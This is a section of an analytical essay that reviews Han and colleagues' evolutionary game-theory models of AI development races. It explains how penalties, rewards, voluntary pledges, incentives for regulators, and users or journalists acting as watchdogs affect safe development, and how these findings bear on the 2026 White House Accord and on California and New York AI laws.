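Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race for money. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had moved further won 100 units, and UNSAFE again gave a speed of 1.5. Only the winner, or players who tied, risked losing everything, and this risk grew with their share of unsafe moves up to a maximum of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9.

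This race's thresholds differ from those above because its prize is small and its end time does not depend on how fast the players move. Applying the same two tests to its expected payoffs gives thresholds of about 0.13 and 0.66, so each of the three maximum risks falls in a different zone. If everyone always played safe or always played unsafe, unsafe play should prevail at 0.1 and 0.6 and collapse at 0.9. Participants did play UNSAFE more often at 0.1 than at the higher risks, but the rates at 0.6 and 0.9 did not differ significantly, and unsafe play was still frequent at 0.9.

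The rival's previous move predicted unsafe play better than the level of risk did. Participants also tended to take more risks when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, and they present them as exploratory. They then added a fourth strategy to the model, which starts with UNSAFE and afterwards copies the rival. With weak selection and frequent random changes of strategy, the new model roughly reproduced the differences between the three groups. But they chose those settings to fit the data, so the match is limited support for the model. For a regulator, the more useful finding is that unsafe play did not drop sharply between risk levels of 0.6 and 0.9, which is a reason not to assume that high risk alone will make developers careful.

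### Sprints before marathons

In their 2021 article for general readers in The Conversation, Han and his co-authors used the race model's results to argue that one rule for all of the hundreds of AI races would work badly. They advised regulators to find out how long each race is likely to last and deal first with the "AI sprints", because developers who ignored safety always won these in the simulations. They thought "AI marathons" needed rules less urgently, because careful developers sometimes won them and regulation kept these races from reaching their potential.

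The article omits two exceptions in the technical paper that matter to a regulator. Safety prevails even in a sprint if the disaster risk is high enough, and at low risk the paper opposes regulating sprints as well. The article's warning about marathons is also less well supported than it sounds, because part of the evidence for excessive caution in late races depends on the model assigning no disaster risk to the conditional strategy.

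Sorting races by duration also ignores the size of the prize, which matters as much as the time it takes to win, because whether a race counts as early depends on the prize per step. A race of a million steps is late if the prize is 10,000, but early if the prize is a billion, which is worth 1,000 per step against an income of 4. A race that lasted for decades could therefore create the same pressures as a short one if the prize were large enough. Regulators who considered only duration might leave the races with the largest prizes until last.

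## What Han advises on penalties, pledges, users and auditors

Under Han's model, regulators should intervene in the dilemma zone of an early race, but they cannot tell it from the innovation zone without knowing the disaster risk. In much of his policy advice, he looks for measures that would work even without that knowledge. He prefers binding pledges to blanket penalties, and he and his co-authors look to users, auditors and journalists to catch developers and regulators who cut corners.

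### Penalties and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties that slow developers down and rewards that speed them up, because speed decides who wins an early race. A developer who punishes always plays SAFE and slows a rival that played UNSAFE in the previous round. The rival's speed falls by s_β, and the punisher's speed falls by s_α because punishing takes effort. A company might slow a rival by reporting it to the authorities.

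Suppose again that an unsafe developer moves at a speed of 1.5, and that punishment costs the punisher 0.3 and the offender 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the offender at 0.5, so the punisher wins. Over a race of 100 steps, the paper's formulas give the punisher about 0.7 per round, in units of B/W (the prize per step), and the offender almost nothing. Punishing is risk-dominant over skipping precautions if

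0.5 + 0.7 > (1 − p_r)(0.75 + 0)

This holds at every level of risk, even zero. The penalty therefore discourages unsafe development in the dilemma zone, as intended, but it also does so in the innovation zone, which Han and his co-authors consider over-regulation.

Less efficient penalties have weaker effects. If punishment slows each side by 1, the punisher stops moving and the offender still wins, slowly. Punishers then prevail over unsafe developers only at risks above about 0.6, so the lower part of the dilemma zone is unchanged. If punishment slows each side by 1.5 or more, neither can finish, and punishers prevail throughout the zone. Han and colleagues conclude that strong punishment can improve safety even when it is inefficient, although in this case it does so by halting the race. Unsafe developers also keep returning, because they outcompete careful developers who don't punish,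 and those careful developers can replace the punishers.

Rewards did not suppress risk-taking in the innovation zone. In the dilemma zone, they helped only if the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost, and penalties usually worked at least as well. If the giver loses 1.5 in speed and the recipient gains 3, rewarders beat unsafe developers when the risk is above 0.44, while careful developers who don't give rewards need a risk above 0.78. Even so, rewarders stay rare, because a careful developer can accept rewards without giving any.

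Han and colleagues advise regulators to use rewards when they don't know the risk, and penalties when they can establish early that it is high, as with new aircraft or medical products. But if a failure could badly hurt the public, not knowing the risk may be a reason to choose penalties.

### Pledges with a penalty attached

Han's main answer to over-regulation is the voluntary commitment, a pledge under which anyone who signs and then breaks it can be penalized. In the commitment model of Han and colleagues, two developers can agree before a race to play SAFE in every round, and the agreement holds only if both sign.

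| Strategy | Signs? | Against a signatory | Against a non-signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing signatory | Yes | SAFE, and punishes cheating | UNSAFE |
| Lenient signatory | Yes | SAFE, and never punishes | UNSAFE |
| Cheat | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| Careful non-signatory | No | SAFE | SAFE |
| Open risk-taker | No | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |

Developers who took risks openly prevailed in the innovation zone, signatories who punished prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and careful non-signatories prevailed at higher risks. In each zone, the population mostly did what was best for developers as a group.

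This works because of how signatories treat developers who refuse to sign. When a signatory meets an open risk-taker, they have no agreement, so both play UNSAFE and each earns (1 − p_r)s/2, the same as when two open risk-takers meet. Two signatories earn 1/2 each. Ignoring the cost of joining, signing is therefore risk-dominant over open risk-taking whenever 1/2 exceeds (1 − p_r)s/2, which is the race model's condition for safety to be collectively better. The regulator does not have to know whether that condition holds. At a speed of 1.5 and a risk of 0.6, two signatories earn 0.5 each, while an open risk-taker earns 0.3 whoever it meets, so signing spreads. At a risk of 0.2, open risk-takers earn 0.6 and signing dies out.

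In the model, developers copy one another based on average payoffs that already include the chance of disaster, but a real company sees only its rivals' results so far. If disasters are rare, reckless companies may look more successful than careful ones for years, and the pledge could fail to attract signatories in the races that need it.

The pledge also depends on an effective penalty. With the efficient punishment described above, a cheat loses the race to the signatory who punishes it. When punishment set the punisher and the cheat back by 1 each, Han and colleagues found that some developers signed and cheated. They suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as one remedy. In another version, an outside institution such as the European Union slows the cheats down without burdening the other signatories. The results were similar, but a smaller penalty improved safety less in the dilemma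 zone.

A reckless developer can decline to sign the pledge without being punished. In the model, signatories drop their own precautions when they race against such a developer, so it gains no head start. In the dilemma zone it then earns less than the signatories earn among themselves, and imitation should eventually lead it to sign. Until it does, both sides are unsafe in every race it enters. A leading company that never signed could keep much of an industry unsafe, and a regulator could hardly endorse a pledge that let careful companies drop their precautions because a competitor had refused to sign.

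Han and colleagues report similar levels of safety when signatories stay safe against everyone. But the simple explanation does not apply to that version, because an open risk-taker would win the whole prize against a signatory and would be risk-dominant over it at any risk below 0.78. Signatories would therefore have to spread mainly by replacing cheats.

Developers join the pledge when safety is better for them, so it does not correct for harm to anyone else. The model also covers only agreements between two parties, and Han and his co-authors leave pledges among larger groups to future work. They say ordinary legal contracts could enforce their pledges, whereas an earlier proposal for sharing AI profits with society would need significant new legal infrastructure. Yet they also expect that a worldwide race would need an international institution to enforce pledges, and that institution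 would itself be considerable new infrastructure.

### Paying regulators to do their job

Penalties work only if someone looks for violations, and regulators may prefer to save the effort. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with the game of users, developers and regulators that Buscemi and colleagues later had language models play. The journal version appeared in *Applied Mathematics and Computation* in 2026.

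In the basic version of the model, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules. Enforcement only adds costs, so they stop, and even a severe fine for unsafe developers changes nothing because nobody imposes it. Alalawi and colleagues then added a reward for regulators for every unsafe developer they caught. This produced some safe development, but only for products that benefit users even when unsafe. When unsafe products harmed users, trust never developed and nobody adopted AI. The reward also stops working once developers comply, because regulators then have nobody to catch. They stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns.

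Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, found a similar trap in regulatory markets. Under this proposal, governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to check that they meet them. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good testing. Companies see its choice before deciding how safe to be, and some are safe only if the testing is good. A bounty for catching unsafe companies fails because good testing deters companies from being unsafe, so a regulator that invests in it has higher costs and earns no bounties.

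Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays private regulators unless it finds that they missed unsafe conduct they should have detected. As a rough example, suppose good testing costs 1 more per company than poor testing and deters all unsafe conduct, while poor testing misses everything. If the government pays g per company and discovers half of the failures, a diligent regulator keeps g − 1 and a careless one expects g/2, so the diligent regulator earns more if g is above 2. If the government discovers only a tenth of the failures, g has to be above 10.

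The scheme therefore depends on a government that can itself find unsafe AI systems, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. Private regulators can extend that ability but not replace it. Good testing must also detect enough violations to deter companies. Bova and colleagues found that such a market balances safety and innovation better than direct government regulation when the risk is uncertain. They warn that generous payments lead to over-regulation when the risk is low, but make an exception where AI could do great harm to outsiders.

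### Users and journalists as watchdogs

Alalawi and colleagues' other remedy relies on users who adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record, so a regulator that neglects enforcement loses its funding. If all users do this and all developers comply, a regulator with funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5 gains 3.5 by enforcing. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 and the remedy fails. These users can then make matters worse, because they turn down unsafe products that would still have benefited them.

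This remedy assumes that users know the regulator's record and never trust blindly. But once every regulator enforced the rules, users who stopped checking that record would do just as well as those who kept checking. If enough users stopped, regulators could neglect enforcement again.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Han co-wrote, takes up this problem by defining trust as checking less often. A user and a developer meet for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the product, some never do, and some check every round and stop adopting after an unsafe one. Two other strategies reduce checking, one after three safe rounds in a row and the other after three unsafe ones. In the main example, adoption is worth 4 per round to a developer, safety costs 0.5 and the official penalty for an unsafe product is only 0.1. With users who never check, an unsafe developer earns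 3.9 per round and a safe one 3.5. With users who always check, the unsafe developer loses them after one round and averages 0.39 per round.

Low checking costs therefore made developers safe despite the weak penalty. When a check cost 0.5, an eighth of what a safe product was worth to the user, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and adoption collapsed. Simulated players who learned by trial and error instead of copying others stayed safe at somewhat higher checking costs, because a few of them always kept checking.

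Bashir and colleagues conclude that neither regulation alone nor blind trust is enough. But in their model, safe development is stable even if users never check, provided the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, because every unsafe developer with customers incurs the penalty. Their case for vigilant users is therefore strongest where official penalties are weak or often evaded. They advise policymakers to make checking cheaper through standard documentation, accessible audits and independent evaluations.

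The press can do some of the checking for users. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, which Han co-authored, modelled users who can pay for a reliable news source or follow a free one that is right only half the time. They cite a Vox investigation after which OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it. In the model, good journalism kept development safe much of the time if it was accurate enough and neither the news nor safety cost too much. A safe product was worth 0.4 each to the user and the developer. With the other values fixed, safety broke down when news cost a user more than about 0.35 or precautions cost a developer more than about 0.25.

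Here too, users have less reason to pay for reliable news when most developers are safe. In one of their examples, the reliable source is right 90 per cent of the time and costs 0.05, and a user who adopts an unsafe product loses 0.8. Under their payoffs, once about 88 per cent of developers are safe, users do better by adopting every product without paying for news. The share of unsafe developers then rises until the news is worth buying again.

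The outcome also depends on the starting point. In the version with very large populations, 38.6 per cent of the starting points that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried ended with no safe development and no adoption. Smaller simulated populations, in which players occasionally tried something new, could escape that state. The model omits media bias and harm to people who do not use the product. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues call the media a powerful soft regulator, which is too strong for a mechanism that regularly lets unsafe products back onto the market, especially if the harm is irreversible.

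### Advice for regulators and for laboratories

Almost all of this advice is for governments. Alalawi and colleagues want them to build up their own expertise, subsidise organisations that make AI regulation more effective, and keep a register of AI models so that users can see who tested what. They also suggest that testers publish their planned experiments in advance, and they cite Britain's AI Safety Institute as an investment worth following. The papers report no case of a policymaker using their game-theory models.

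Han's 2022 survey adds that the timing of public spending matters. In general cooperation games, an outside body can pay players to cooperate. Han reports that timing these payments according to how many players already cooperate can achieve more for the money than paying constantly. On networks, the body can also target players according to how their neighbours behave, but where a few players are very well connected, badly chosen payments can help others exploit the cooperators. The results also depend heavily on the selection intensity β, so a regulator would need to know how strongly companies respond to each other's success to work out the cheapest scheme.

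Laboratories get much less guidance. The models imply that laboratories should sign enforceable safety agreements with rivals, share knowledge and staff with careful companies, and refuse to help reckless ones. In the commitment model, signing early carries little competitive risk, because a lone signatory among open risk-takers acts as unsafely as they do and earns the same, apart from any cost of joining. That is poor advice for a laboratory that believes the danger is real. The models also reduce safety to a choice between two actions, so they don't show which precautions a laboratory should take, and they leave out competition law, which may restrict agreements to slow a rival down.

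### The White House Accord and the state laws

Han's commitment paper predates the American arrangements of 2026, so applying it to them goes beyond what he says there. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, is a set of voluntary commitments, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Han's pledge is also voluntary, but his result depends on a penalty for breaking it. Unless breaching the accord carries a penalty, his model gives no reason to expect companies to keep their word. *Both Eyes Open* also raises the question of whether auditors lose anything if they miss a danger.

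California and New York instead impose duties on large developers, whether or not they have made pledges. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Han's warning about blanket penalties applies only weakly to such duties, because publishing and reporting slow a developer down much less than a ban on risky development. They also make checking easier, as Bashir and colleagues recommend. But they look weak as a deterrent by the standards of Han's early race, where only the prize and the speed of reaching it matter. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of a covered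 developer's annual revenue.
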